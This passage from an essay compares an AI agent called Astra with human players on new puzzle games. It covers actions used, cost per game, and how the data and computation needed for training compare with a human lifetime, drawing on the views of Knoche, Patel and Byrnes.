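With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Some similar results are less impressive than they look. In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), an agent with specially designed software typically used 77% as many actions as people, but only on the 143 of 183 levels it completed. It may well have failed on the levels where it would have needed the most actions. This problem barely applies to Astra, which scores nearly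 100%.

People may also use more actions than they need. Pressing a key takes a fraction of a second, so trying it is often quicker than working out the answer. By the standard of resource rationality, a person who wants to finish the game soon should take the extra actions. The baseline therefore measures how many observations people use, which may be more than they need.

The count of actions starts when the game starts, so it leaves out everything Astra learned in training. The games are new, and the foundation keeps the ones it uses for scoring private, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised them. But it had already learned what to expect of objects, mazes and rules from an enormous amount of data, just as an adult has from decades of life. Its success supports Knoche's view that a learner with good enough priors needs few examples, but doesn't answer Patel's complaint about how much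 data it takes to acquire those priors.

### Are these better designs?

Astra uses fewer moves, but running it costs much more than paying a person to play. The private set the foundation used contains 55 games, so even the cheapest run in the table cost about $340 per game. The foundation paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game finished. It estimates that the energy a player's brain uses during one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. The price of running Astra also covers computers and possibly profit, so it isn't directly comparable to that energy estimate.

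Training looks less wasteful when we count how many copies of a model use it. Every person has to learn to read and count from the beginning, while a company trains a model once and can run as many copies as its computers allow. If training takes 500 to 5,000 lifetimes of computation, it takes less than one lifetime per person once the copies do the work of more than 5,000 people. For training data to fall below one lifetime's worth per person, the copies would have to do the work of about 200,000 people, assuming 40 trillion tokens for the model and 200 million words for each person.

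Patel accepts this, and he thinks companies can profitably automate common tasks even with very inefficient training. Sharing the cost of training helps less when the data don't exist. If a scientist has the results of only 20 experiments on a new material, a million copies of a model will have the same 20 results. They can do better than her only by bringing more relevant knowledge or thinking harder.

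A designer who has few observations of each new situation would therefore prefer Astra to a person, at least in games like these, but one who has only a childhood's worth of data to start with would prefer the brain. Today's machines needed far more data and computation than people to become good reasoners, so they don't confirm the hope that a better design could reason better than people with less of every resource.

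They don't refute it either, since their makers had plenty of text and little reason to use less of it. Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card would be enough for a machine to learn, starting from nothing, to think as well and as fast as a person. Such a card would take nearly 40 years to perform 10^23 FLOP, the low estimate for a human lifetime. Knoche thinks training will take at least a thousand times as much computation as the best such card can provide. He expects most further reductions in data to require more computation, whereas Byrnes expects an undiscovered method to reduce both.
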